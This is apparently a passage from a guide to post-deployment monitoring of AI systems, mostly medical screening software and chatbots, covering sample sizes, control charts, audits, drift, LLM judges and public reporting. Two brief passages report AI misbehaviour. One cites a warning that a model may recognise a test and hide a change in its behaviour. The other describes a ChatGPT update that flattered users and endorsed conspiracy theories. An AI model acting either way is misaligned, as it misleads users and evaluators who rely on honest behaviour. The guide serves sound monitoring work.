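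*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that averages can mask declines in performance. It recommends that teams decide beforehand how large a fall they will tolerate, then test whether performance has fallen by more than that. A team can compare current performance with the level at launch or with a fixed minimum, and the two comparisons can give different results. Software whose sensitivity drops from 95% to 88% has deteriorated, even if it still meets a minimum of 85%.

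### How long does it take to detect a fall?

When a team reports each subgroup separately, small groups take a long time to produce enough evidence. A standard test assumes that sensitivity is still 90% and raises an alarm only if the results would be surprising in that case. The team has to choose two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, here 5%. Power is the chance of an alarm when sensitivity has fallen by the amount the team cares about, here 80%. The test is one-sided because the team is looking only for a fall.

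NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of verified cases such a test needs:

N = ((a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁))²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The values of a and b come from the bell curve, and are 1.645 for a 5% significance level and 0.842 for 80% power. The square roots measure how much a single result, found or missed, varies by chance. For a fall from 90% to 80%:

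N = ((1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 69

| Fall in sensitivity | Verified sick people needed | Weeks, all patients (20 sick a week) | Weeks, subgroup (2 sick a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 13 | 127 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 4 | 35 |
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 90% to 60% | 10 | 1 | 5 |

The programme could detect a fall in sensitivity to 80% within a month for patients as a whole, but would need about 35 weeks for the minority-language group. Detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as long. The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed when numbers are small. Among 69 sick people, the team would expect about seven misses at the old sensitivity and 14 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 12. An exact calculation gives that rule a 75% chance of detecting the fall. A correction on the NIST page adds 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 cases, which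 brings the total to 79 and the wait to 40 weeks.

The 69 sick people have to include those the software missed. To find everyone it missed, specialists would have to check all the people in the subgroup whom the software cleared, more than 3,200 over the 35 weeks. If they checked only half of this group, the evidence would build up even more slowly.

The team can shorten the wait by combining its results with those of other regions that use the same software, or by accepting more false alarms. The usual 5% significance level is only a convention, and at 20% the test needs just 35 cases, or 18 weeks. The extra false alarms may be worth accepting if each one leads to a few days of extra image reading, while a missed deterioration leads to people losing their sight.

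A monitoring team should not wait for statistical proof of rare but severe harms. If none of n patients suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in n patients. After 3,000 screenings without a known case of sight loss, a rate of one in 1,000 would still be plausible, which would mean about 52 cases a year among the 52,000 people the programme screens. The programme therefore sets its threshold for reports of sight loss at a single case.

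A team that finds no deterioration should also say how much it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test for changes in chatbot behaviour whose results include this. In the eye programme, if the software has found 18 of the subgroup's first 20 sick people, its estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. A report that gives only the 90% makes the software look safer than the evidence shows.

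### Control charts

Many teams want to watch an indicator continuously instead of testing it once. They can use a control chart, a tool from statistical process control (SPC) that plots the indicator over time with a limit on each side of its usual level. The engineer Walter Shewhart, who devised these charts for factories, set the limits three standard deviations from the average. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* explains that he considered this a reasonable balance between needless investigations and missed problems. With these limits, a stable process produces a false alarm about once in 370 points, according to the statistical software maker Analyse-it.

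The programme's threshold for ungradable images is 15% at any clinic, against a baseline of 10%. Suppose ten clinics each photograph 100 people a week. One standard deviation in a clinic's weekly rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or three percentage points. Shewhart's upper limit, three standard deviations above the baseline, would therefore be 19%, which is higher than the programme's threshold.

| Alarm if ungradable images exceed | False alarms a year, ten clinics | Average wait if one clinic's true rate rises to 15% |
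|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21 | 2 weeks |
| 19% | 1 | 9 weeks |

The lower threshold is better here because a manager only has to check a camera when an alarm goes off. If each alarm closed the clinic, 21 false alarms a year would be too many.

A Shewhart chart treats each week separately, so it can be slow to reveal a small change that persists. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they pass a limit, which makes it good at detecting gradual shifts, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025). To detect a rise in missed disease from 10% to 20%, the team could add six points for each sick person the software misses and subtract one for each it finds, never letting the total fall below zero. At a 10% miss rate, the points average −0.3 per sick person, so the total tends to stay low. If the rate rises to 20%, they average +0.4 and the total climbs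 toward the limit.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used such charts at two British hospital trusts to monitor two commercial programs that read chest X-rays. They adjusted the charts for patients' age and sex, so that a run of older patients would not look like a change in the software. To set each limit, they simulated 5,000 periods in which nothing had changed and chose a value that gave a false alarm in about 5% of them. They tested the platform on old X-rays, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

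### Too many tests

The 35-week calculation assumes a single test at the end. If a team repeats the same 5% test every week on all the data so far, it will have a false alarm far more than 5% of the time, because each test adds another chance of one. Sequential tests correct for this by using stricter limits that keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole period at the chosen level. The team can then stop early if the evidence is strong. Without a sequential test, it should fix its review dates in advance. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care that specify when staff review each measure and what they do if it changes.

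Watching many indicators has the same effect. Spain's AI agency lists 27 in its guideline. If a team tested each of them every week at the 5% level, it would get about 70 false alarms a year. With Shewhart's stricter limits, it would get about four. But if it split each indicator by ten clinics and two language groups, it would have 540 charts and about 76 false alarms a year, even with Shewhart's limits.

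Luis and colleagues ran a separate chart for each X-ray finding, product and direction of change, without correcting for the number of charts. Four charts signalled a change, including one that suggested a program had begun to report too many masses in the middle of the chest. The researchers acknowledge that some of these signals may be due to chance.

Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. A hospital with hundreds of charts can tolerate some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. A simpler option is to confirm an alarm with new data before doing anything drastic. If a chart has a 5% chance of a false alarm, two independent samples will both give one only 0.25% of the time. But patients remain exposed while the team collects the second sample, so it should take easy precautions in the meantime, such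 as having a specialist read the affected clinic's images.

### When the truth arrives late

All these methods need outcomes, which often arrive late. A patient who wrongly gets an all-clear may not lose sight for years. Even hospital results come in gradually, and the early ones can mislead. If the hospital sees the most urgent patients first, most of the first results for any month will confirm the disease. The software's precision will then look best in the latest month, and that month's figure will fall as the remaining results arrive.

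When recent results are incomplete, the team can compare months after the same length of follow-up. It could judge the patients screened in May by what it knew six weeks later, and do the same for June. For outcomes that take years, it can use a surrogate, an earlier result that tends to predict the later one. Dolin and colleagues mention readmission to hospital within 30 days as a surrogate for readmission within 90. In eye screening, a specialist's reading of the photograph can stand in for a full examination. A surrogate can be noisy or become less reliable over time, so the team should check it against the real outcome once that is known.

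A monitoring team can check predictions against outcomes that arrive later only if it has kept the predictions. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested stored its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted the data from the second of two trusts too late, so they could report changes in the X-rays and in the software's output only for the first.

### When nobody checks the people the software cleared

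*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on auditing labels assigned by AI, describes checking only flagged records as common practice, but such checks can't reveal missed cases. In the programme's new region, the software flags about 67 people a week, of whom 18 are sick, and clears 933, of whom two are sick. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, the share of flagged people with the disease would fall only from 27% to 25%.

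The team needs a random audit sample of cleared patients to measure the misses, like the 50 whose images the programme's specialists already read each week. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes this for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, because the software's reports can no longer be compared with human ones as usual. The specialists should see the audited images mixed with flagged ones, so they don't know which images the software cleared.

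A small audit finds few missed cases where disease is rare. In the new region, the weekly audit of 50 images will find one only about every nine weeks. The team can find them more often by choosing more patients from groups where misses are more likely. Suppose 93 of the 933 cleared patients had scores just below the threshold, and on average one of the two missed cases is among them. If specialists read 25 images from this group and 25 from the other 840 patients, they will find a missed case about every three weeks.

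To estimate the total, the team then has to weight each case by how unlikely it was to be picked. A miss in the borderline group counts as 93 ÷ 25, or about four, and a miss among the others counts as 840 ÷ 25, or about 34, so one surprising case can change the estimate sharply. The team may also have to wait before reaching a verdict. *Who Is the Regression About?* describes a pilot of 400 records that contained only four misses and was too small to support a verdict.

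Audits also raise ethical concerns that depend on what they do to people. Rereading a photograph doesn't burden the patient, and may save the sight of someone the software missed. Calling healthy people in for another examination makes them lose a day's work and causes some worry. For a welfare-fraud model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, a random audit would mean investigating people who have given no cause for suspicion. A city could reduce that burden by checking only documents it already holds and continuing payments during the check, and it could also use the audit to correct underpayments. If the only way to audit a system is to search innocent people's homes, the city should consider whether it can justify running a system whose misses it can't measure.

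### When a good warning makes the software look wrong

A warning that prevents harm can count as a false alarm, as with the sepsis alerts described earlier. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led doctors to order antibiotics more often and sooner. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affects monitoring, using a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

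In an invented example, the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return to hospital without extra care. The hospital gives all 100 a follow-up appointment, which prevents half of the returns. Because 20 patients return, the model's precision appears to be 20% instead of 40%. If staff stopped trusting the model and cancelled the appointments, its measured precision would rise to 40% and 20 more patients would return.

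One remedy is to leave some treatment decisions to chance. If the hospital randomly selects 20 of the 100 flagged patients for ordinary care and eight of them return, it has an unbiased estimate, 40%, of the return rate under ordinary care. But it has also withheld a useful appointment from 20 people, and about four of them will return to hospital as a result. Random selection is easiest to defend when nobody yet knows whether the appointments help, or when there are too few and a lottery is a fair way to share them. Randomly withholding antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis would be indefensible.

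The other remedy is to adjust for the care each patient received, giving more weight to flagged patients who did not receive it. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced the decision to provide care, and if some flagged patients went without it. Doctors may follow a more accurate model more consistently, which leaves fewer of these patients to learn from.

Feng and colleagues simulated both remedies alongside an uncorrected monitor. When the model got worse for every patient, the uncorrected monitor was the fastest to raise an alarm, partly because the model's success had already lowered its measured precision. In other scenarios, it was among the slowest. The most powerful corrected method compared predicted risks with actual outcomes within groups of patients, taking their treatment into account, and checked for overconfident predictions. Random assignment sped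 up detection only in some cases. These were simulations of one kind of model, so a hospital would need to repeat them with its own figures.

The problem affects forecasts more than detection. An eye disease is present or absent when the nurse takes the photograph, so later treatment doesn't change whether the software was right.

### What can input drift show?

A team that can't wait for outcomes can check whether the inputs have changed. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

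- covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome doesn't, for example because older patients start to come;
- label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter;
- concept drift, in which the same inputs come to mean something different, as when a radio stops being a sign of wealth.

An input monitor can detect covariate shift and sometimes label shift, but it can't detect pure concept drift, because the inputs look the same as before.

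Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested input monitoring on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death in hospital. At one hospital, the monitor detected changes in the numbers of two kinds of blood test, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. But the monitor found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another blood test. It also found none for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, though checking 14 days at a time revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Averaging over a long period or over all patients can hide a problem confined to one month or one subgroup.

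Input monitors can also raise alarms about harmless changes. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) altered the internal numbers that two X-ray models compute from an image, without changing any output. A monitor that tracked the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while one that tracked the outputs raised none. The study then changed the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Both models were too inaccurate on these images to pass the study's quality check, so the results help explain what alarms mean but don't measure how well any product works.

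The X-rays that an input monitor flags can still be useful, because a hospital can retake a bad X-ray long before anyone knows the patient's outcome. At the first British trust, Luis and colleagues' monitor flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and 90% of those had real faults, such as a badly positioned patient. That count is not itself evidence of drift, because the method sets its threshold to flag nearly a tenth of its training images.

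Luis and colleagues also tracked how often staff accepted the software's findings. At the second trust, acceptance rose from about 70% to just over 80% across ten sessions. Staff may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it. Without ground truth, the researchers could not tell which.

Alarms about inputs are therefore most useful for deciding where to audit more closely. If images from one clinic change, the programme can move more of its audit sample there for a few weeks. The ordinary audit still has to continue when the inputs look stable.

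### How to monitor a language model's answers

A chatbot's answers have no single verified outcome to check them against, so somebody has to judge them. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), which describes an AI agent inside a hospital's record system, warns against relying on later audits or users' complaints to check quality.

The most direct method is for experts to read a random sample of answers. In a trial protocol for a chatbot that advises heart patients, *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, two clinical experts review 20% of the answers each week for accuracy, completeness, safety and clarity, and a third settles disagreements. But a sample can miss rare errors. If experts read 300 answers and find none dangerous, up to about 1% of all answers could still be dangerous.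 The protocol also uses the errors to update the chatbot every week, which helps patients but means that each week's sample comes from a slightly different chatbot.

Random samples also differ from week to week because users ask different things. A fixed set of test questions, like the list with lawyer-checked answers described earlier, removes that variation. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including past failures in the set and rerunning it whenever the supplier, the model version, the instructions or the underlying documents change. In a small trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from one model passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. This suggested that the supplier had made an unannounced change, but randomness in the model's output could also explain the failure.

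Xu and Wu (2026) show in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that a deployer who looks only at average scores can miss real deterioration. They asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three of their tests, by 1.9 to 7.3 percentage points. Yet on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions in each test, the success rate fell by at least 20 points and by more than chance could explain. Xu and Wu chose hard tests on which the models' answers varied, so the share might be lower for everyday questions. But if it were 5% for a city's list of 200 questions, the answers to ten of them would get worse, possibly including one about eviction.

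Trying each question once is not enough to identify real changes. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of smaller models in which a single try missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose results had not. Scoring rules can also affect how large a decline appears. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below it when the scoring ignored small differences in format. Software that expects an exact format could fail because of differences that a person reading the answers might not notice.

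Fixed questions don't cover new topics, and the supplier's next model may have learned published questions in training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* warns that a model may recognise a test and hide a change, and that a model can pass a safety test with step-by-step reasoning switched on but fail it with reasoning off. The deployer should therefore test the service with the same settings its users get, and keep reading the answers they receive.

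### Can a language model do the judging?

Expert time is expensive, so many teams use another language model to grade the answers. The evidence on these judges is mixed. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models scored within one point of clinicians 79% to 93% of the time, depending on what they were rating, while clinicians scored within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time. The panel agreed with clinicians least on clinical safety. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* also found that the judge agreed closely with doctors when grading answers to patients' questions about medical procedures, but recommends using it to choose which answers people should review, not to replace them.

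Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, looked at specific failures instead of overall agreement. They tested six openly available models as judges of German hospital texts and compared them with clinical experts. The judges caught 13% to 90% of clinical errors, depending on the model and its instructions. When the researchers swapped the order of two discharge summaries, the judges reversed 17% to 34% of their choices, and the reversals favoured AI-written summaries over human-written ones. The best commercial models may do better, but European privacy law limits sending patient data to outside servers. Landing within one point on a rating scale is also easier than catching every dangerous sentence, which may explain part of the difference between these results.

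Adding more judges is not a dependable solution, because judges that share a blind spot will make the same mistakes. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and combining the models' verdicts did not improve on the best single judge.

A biased judge can still detect change. If it is equally lenient toward the chatbot before and after an update, the bias cancels out when the team compares the scores. The team has to use the same version of the judge both times, or a difference in scores may come from a change in the judge. The bias also won't cancel out if the updated chatbot writes in a style the judge scores more highly.

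To estimate how many answers are harmful, experts need to check a random sample of those the judge passed. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 answers and flags 50, of which experts confirm that 30 are harmful. The experts then read 100 of the 950 that passed and find four more harmful ones, which suggests about 38 in all 950. The best estimate is therefore 68 harmful answers, more than twice the number the judge found. Because the sample contained only four harmful answers, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 124. The team can narrow that range only by having experts read more answers.

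## How can the people affected help to find harm?

Specialists who reread eye scans and experts who check a chatbot's answers can find mistakes only in cases that somebody recorded. Suppose 1,100 people come to the eye-screening programme each week, and 100 go home before the photograph because the queue is too long. The software's log contains only the other 1,000, so the team will calculate the same sensitivity whether the 100 who left were healthy or going blind. A count of arrivals would show that people left, but someone would have to ask them to learn why.

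Records also omit many costs. Hospital data show that half of the programme's referred patients do not see a specialist within four weeks, but phoning them might reveal that the journey costs a farm labourer two days' pay. People may also object to a system's purpose, as welfare recipients in Amsterdam did when they opposed the city's fraud model.

People can report only the harm they notice. A patient who receives a wrong all-clear has no reason to complain until their sight gets worse, and Black patients in the United States had no way of knowing that hospital software had ranked them too low for extra care. Consultation therefore can't replace the random audit of cleared patients.

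### Whom to ask

A team can start by dividing people according to their relation to the system. The table does this for the eye-screening programme.

| Group | Who they are here | What they may notice | What they are unlikely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary users, who operate the system | Nurses | Rejected images, confusing messages | Whether an all-clear was right |
| Secondary users, who act on its output | Hospital specialists | Needless referrals, patients who come too late | Who never came |
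| Intended beneficiaries | People with diabetes | Long waits, travel costs, results they did not understand | How other patients fared |
| Others affected | Relatives who drive patients, other eye patients who wait longer | Lost income, delays | That software plays a part |

The people at greatest risk are not always users or beneficiaries. If a city names taxpayers as the beneficiaries of a welfare-fraud model, the welfare applicants are among the "others affected". The women who collect firewood at Corbett are also in this group.

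To find the people affected, a team can follow one case from start to finish and list everyone who supplies data, acts on the result, or loses time or money because of it. It should then do the same for a false alarm, a missed case and a day when the system is down. Receptionists, interpreters and local charities may know people who have stopped using the service.

The list will go out of date. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, recommends that teams assess the effects on stakeholders during design, after testing the model, and repeatedly after launch. The more harm a system could do, the more often teams should reassess it. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, advises teams to watch for new groups of users whom a system may treat differently, and to pair monitoring software with staff who can respond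 to the people affected.

### What each method can find

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and appeals | Serious errors in single cases, and faults that recur | People who don't know about the error or can't afford a dispute |
| Surveys | How common a known problem is, including among people who never complain | Problems nobody thought to ask about, and people who don't reply |
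| Standing panels | Objections to the purpose, and gradual changes | The experience of people unlike the members |
| Community audits | Patterns that no single person can see | Harm that only the deployer's data could confirm |
| Staff reports | Details of an error soon after it happens | Errors that staff correct without telling anyone |

Someone has to sort the appeals by cause to find a shared fault like Robodebt's. Suppose a benefits office loses 40 appeals in three months, and 25 of them come from people with seasonal jobs. Each caseworker sees one unusual case, but together the appeals suggest that the system misreads irregular pay. A dispute mechanism like the one Jalisco's forest team planned could produce similar evidence if, for example, most successful appeals came from shaded farms.

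Staff can describe errors in more detail, but a few people may write most of the reports. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors' comments on software that listens to consultations and drafts the medical notes. In one large American hospital system, 470 doctors used the software in 50,123 consultations and sent 467 comments. One doctor wrote 151 of them, and 415 wrote none.

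The researchers set aside 77 comments that did not concern safety. Of the other 390, 72 (18.5%) were about medication, such as wrong drug names or doses. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, but these seem to reflect one specialist who commented often. The sleep medicine comments show that the problems exist, but not that the software is especially bad in that field.

The hospital system also surveyed doctors, most of whom used other suppliers' scribes. The 279 who answered reported invented diagnoses and wrong vaccination records, but some said that the software reduced typing mistakes and needed little editing. The comments linked errors to particular consultations, while the survey gave a more balanced picture of the tools. Neither included patients, who might have noticed different errors in their own notes.

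Community audits can work without the deployer's cooperation. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers used a browser extension from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. A disproportionate share of those videos came from YouTube's own recommendations, and people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. The other audit, FairFare, pooled ride-hailing drivers' pay records. Drivers used the results to organise, and the findings influenced legislation.

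Panels can discuss questions that aren't on any form, but their members are often unrepresentative. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) notes that many public consultations attract the "usual suspects" and that overlapping requests tire people out. A programme could choose some panel members by lottery from its patient list, but it would still have to look elsewhere for people who never registered.

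### What silence means

As with lawsuits, people can drop out at several points before a complaint reaches the deployer. Suppose an automated advice line gives 1,000 people wrong information about a benefit. Half of them realise something went wrong, half of those connect it with the advice line, 40% of those know where to complain, and 20% of those think complaining is worth the trouble, so the deployer receives 20 complaints.

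Reporting also varies between groups. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared complaints to New York's 311 line from buildings in similar physical condition. People in some neighbourhoods rarely complained, even when they had no heat or hot water. Income, household type and English proficiency were all related to how readily people complained. A city that sent inspectors wherever complaints were most common would miss some homes without heat.

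*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a way to measure such gaps without knowing how many problems there are. Once one person has reported a broken street light, the city knows it is broken, so the rate of further reports shows how readily people in that area report problems. Suppose a broken light gets four further reports a month in one district and one in another. If reports arrive at random at these rates, about 2% of broken lights in the first district will go a month without a report, compared with 37% in the second. The method suits faults that many people encounter, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about rent. It can't measure unreported cases of missed eye disease, because each patient has a separate problem.

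To find problems that people don't report, a deployer can phone a random sample of users. If it reaches 500 people and 40 describe a problem, but only four of those 40 had complained, it hears about roughly one in ten of the problems people notice. With even a rough estimate like this, a manager would not treat a lack of complaints as proof of safety. It is also a reason not to set a target for fewer complaints. A manager could meet such a target by hiding the phone number, and a clinic that puts up a clear notice in three languages may get more complaints with no increase in harm.

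### When the consultation tool is an AI system

Particip.ai, one of the five teams in GPAI's 2023 mentoring round, worked on a voicebot to gather citizens' views. A voicebot could reach people who cannot read a form or attend a meeting. But it can over- or under-represent groups, like any other AI system that deals with the public.

Suppose a voicebot phones 900 people who speak the majority language and 100 who speak a minority one. It completes 40% of the majority-language calls but only 10% of the minority-language calls, because it often misunderstands the minority speakers. They then supply ten of 370 interviews, or 2.7% instead of 10%. An analyst could restore the balance by giving each of those ten interviews four times the weight of the others. But if those ten people completed the interview because they also speak the majority language well, they can't represent people who don't.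 If the line also accepts incoming calls, an organised group could make itself overrepresented by having its supporters ring repeatedly.

The software that summarises the interviews can also introduce errors. ECNL, a European organisation that works on civil-society law, lists possible pitfalls of using AI to extract "key arguments" and "sentiment" from thousands of submissions. If one caller in 370 reports that a relative went blind after an all-clear, a summary of the main themes could easily omit what may be the most important call. Some organisers may be tempted to skip the calls. According to People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation*, an OECD report on 50 uses of AI in 22 countries warns against simulating public opinion instead of consulting people. Simulated patients could not alert the programme to a new problem, such as the bus to the hospital no longer running.

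A voicebot can also put critics at risk. A farmer who criticises the official in charge of local subsidies may be easy to identify from a recording, or from a few details in a transcript. If the official finds out, the farmer could lose the subsidy, and the neighbours will learn not to criticise. An independent body could hold the recordings, delete them after transcription and report results only for large groups. Full anonymity would prevent anyone from calling the farmer back to investigate, so callers should be able to choose whether to leave a name.

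### How single reports become evidence

One bad experience rarely shows whether a system has a general fault. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a reporting system in which people report their own experiences, an organisation analyses the reports together, and certain results lead to action.

Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint in its database to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Outside academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed from such patterns. The national vaccine database exists to find side effects that people report unusually often, which are then investigated further.

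Social media can bring reports together by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it flattering them and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. That fault affected many people and made for entertaining posts, but reports of a benefits chatbot misreading one dialect would probably not spread as widely.

Who runs the reporting system also matters. A developer has the most data and can fix the fault, but it can ignore the results. A hospital that bought the software can change how staff use it and put pressure on the supplier. An outside group can use publicity or the courts, but has little evidence beyond the reports.

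### Does one group report too often?

Suppose minority-language speakers make up 10% of the eye-screening patients but send 17.5% of the complaints. This may be because they suffer more harm or because they complain more readily. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a team can draw a conclusion without knowing exactly how readily each group complains.

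The team needs to know each group's share of all users. It also has to assume a limit, b, on over-reporting. For every case of harm, the group may send at most b times as many reports as users in general, counting mistaken reports as well. A group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its reporting rate relative to the average. That rate depends on how often its members suffer harm and how many reports they send per case, so:

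share of reports ÷ share of users = relative harm × relative readiness to report

Since relative readiness is at most b, relative harm must be at least the left-hand side divided by b. Here the left-hand side is 17.5 ÷ 10, or 1.75. If b is 1.25, as in the paper's example, the group suffers harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average user. If the group might complain 1.75 times as readily, that minimum falls to 1, and the figures don't show that the group suffers harm more often than average.

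The 17.5% could also be due to chance, especially if the team checks after every complaint. One of the paper's tests accounts for this by treating the complaints as a series of bets. With b at 1.25, over-reporting alone could raise the group's share of complaints to 12.5%, so the team bets that the true share is higher. It starts with an imaginary dollar and bets a sixteenth of its current money, at odds of 7 to 1, that the next complaint will come from the group. Its money grows by 7/16 if it wins and shrinks by 1/16 if it loses. The team raises the alarm if it ever reaches $20. If the true share is 12.5%, the bets are fair and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

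If the group's true share of complaints is 17.5%, the alarm will go off after about 290 complaints, and if it is 30%, after about 50. A team that tests ten groups at once has to reach $200 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. At a share of 17.5%, that takes more than 500 complaints. The real method adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried three versions of the test on past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. Every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version and how much over-representation it was set to detect. In real time, the test would have flagged them between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Later research confirmed that young men were at higher risk. But the researchers knew which side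 effect to look for, and they had to estimate how many people in each group had received the vaccine.

In the other, harder trial, the researchers took 183,000 loan refusals by three large American lenders and simulated which applicants would complain. They wanted to find groups whose members were often refused despite healthy finances. The groups that the betting test flagged first had, on average, 1.65 to 1.98 times the overall rate of such refusals. But the test could be very slow. When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, it took an average of 638 reports to flag a group if the required over-representation was 1.2 times, and about 16,400 if it was 1.8 times. A faster version sometimes gave poor alarms. In one setting, where people with the weakest finances complained most, the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the overall rate.

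Dai, Gradu and colleagues' method recovered known patterns in two trials, but neither used real complaints about an AI system. The method also can't detect harm that goes unreported. If members of a group suffer twice the average harm but are half as likely to report it, their share of reports will match their share of users. Low reporting from poorer neighbourhoods in New York suggests this could be common, so a deployer still needs random calls and audits.

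### When partners' goals come last

Community organisations can often reach people who would never complain to a government or a company, but they may have little influence over the projects they help. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from charities, government bodies and international organisations about 14 AI projects they had worked on with universities, companies or volunteers. Many had expected a working tool, but only two of the projects were deployed.

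Funders often decided what to build. One organisation offered a technology company several ideas, and the company passed over the one the organisation considered most important. The grant paid for three months of help from a student team, which produced a publication but no tool that anyone used. Another group worked with a university on a model for Indigenous languages. The group wanted the community to use the model, but that project also led to publications instead.

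The partners contributed much more than access to communities. One team collected about a thousand measurements of grass to train a model of grassland quality. In a project to rank environmental complaints, students reported accuracy above 90%, but the government's project manager suspected that the model had learned its training cases too closely. An organisation working on a phone service for mothers had to win their trust first, because earlier health schemes had involved scams. People with such knowledge are well placed to find harm if the project lasts long enough and somebody listens to them.

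Partners also praised the technical teams' expertise, partly because it was real and partly because they felt they had to to get funding. Many lowered their expectations as a project went on, and came to value the learning or publicity it brought. A funder who asked them whether the project had gone well might therefore hear little about its failures.

In the two deployed projects, a chatbot for farmers and a simple linear regression tool for detecting election misinformation, the community organisation had started the project, helped to lead it and obtained training for its staff. Shared leadership may not have caused these two successes, since an organisation with a clear need and enough staff may be more likely both to lead a project and to succeed. Lin and colleagues spoke to the organisations' staff but not to the people they serve, and found the projects through English-language publicity,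 which may have favoured better-funded ones.

### Participation without power

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues call the misuse of consultation "participation-washing". They distinguish three kinds of participation. Participation as work includes labelling images or correcting a system's mistakes, often without pay or consent. In participation as consultation, experts ask people for their views during a short project. Participation as justice requires a lasting partnership. Consultation can be just for show, for example when a city requires workshops before it approves a building project and the experts then ignore what people say. Whoever runs the project can still point to the workshops as evidence of public support.

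Consultation also tends to come after the main decision. OECD's *Citizen participation in the age of artificial intelligence* sets out three levels of participation: information, consultation and engagement. In a consultation, the government asks for views on an issue it has already defined. Patients can then comment on the wording of a result letter, but may have no chance to say they would rather have a second nurse than the software.

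In a 2023 survey cited in the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt opinions given in a public consultation. People who expect nothing to change have little reason to report harm, so token participation can weaken monitoring that relies on their reports.

Sloane and colleagues want people to be able to refuse this work, and to be paid if they accept it. Pay would let the farm labourer join a panel without losing a day's wages. But members may hesitate to criticise a deployer that pays them, just as Lin and colleagues' interviewees hesitated to criticise their funders. Appointing members for a fixed term and having an independent body pay them would reduce that pressure.

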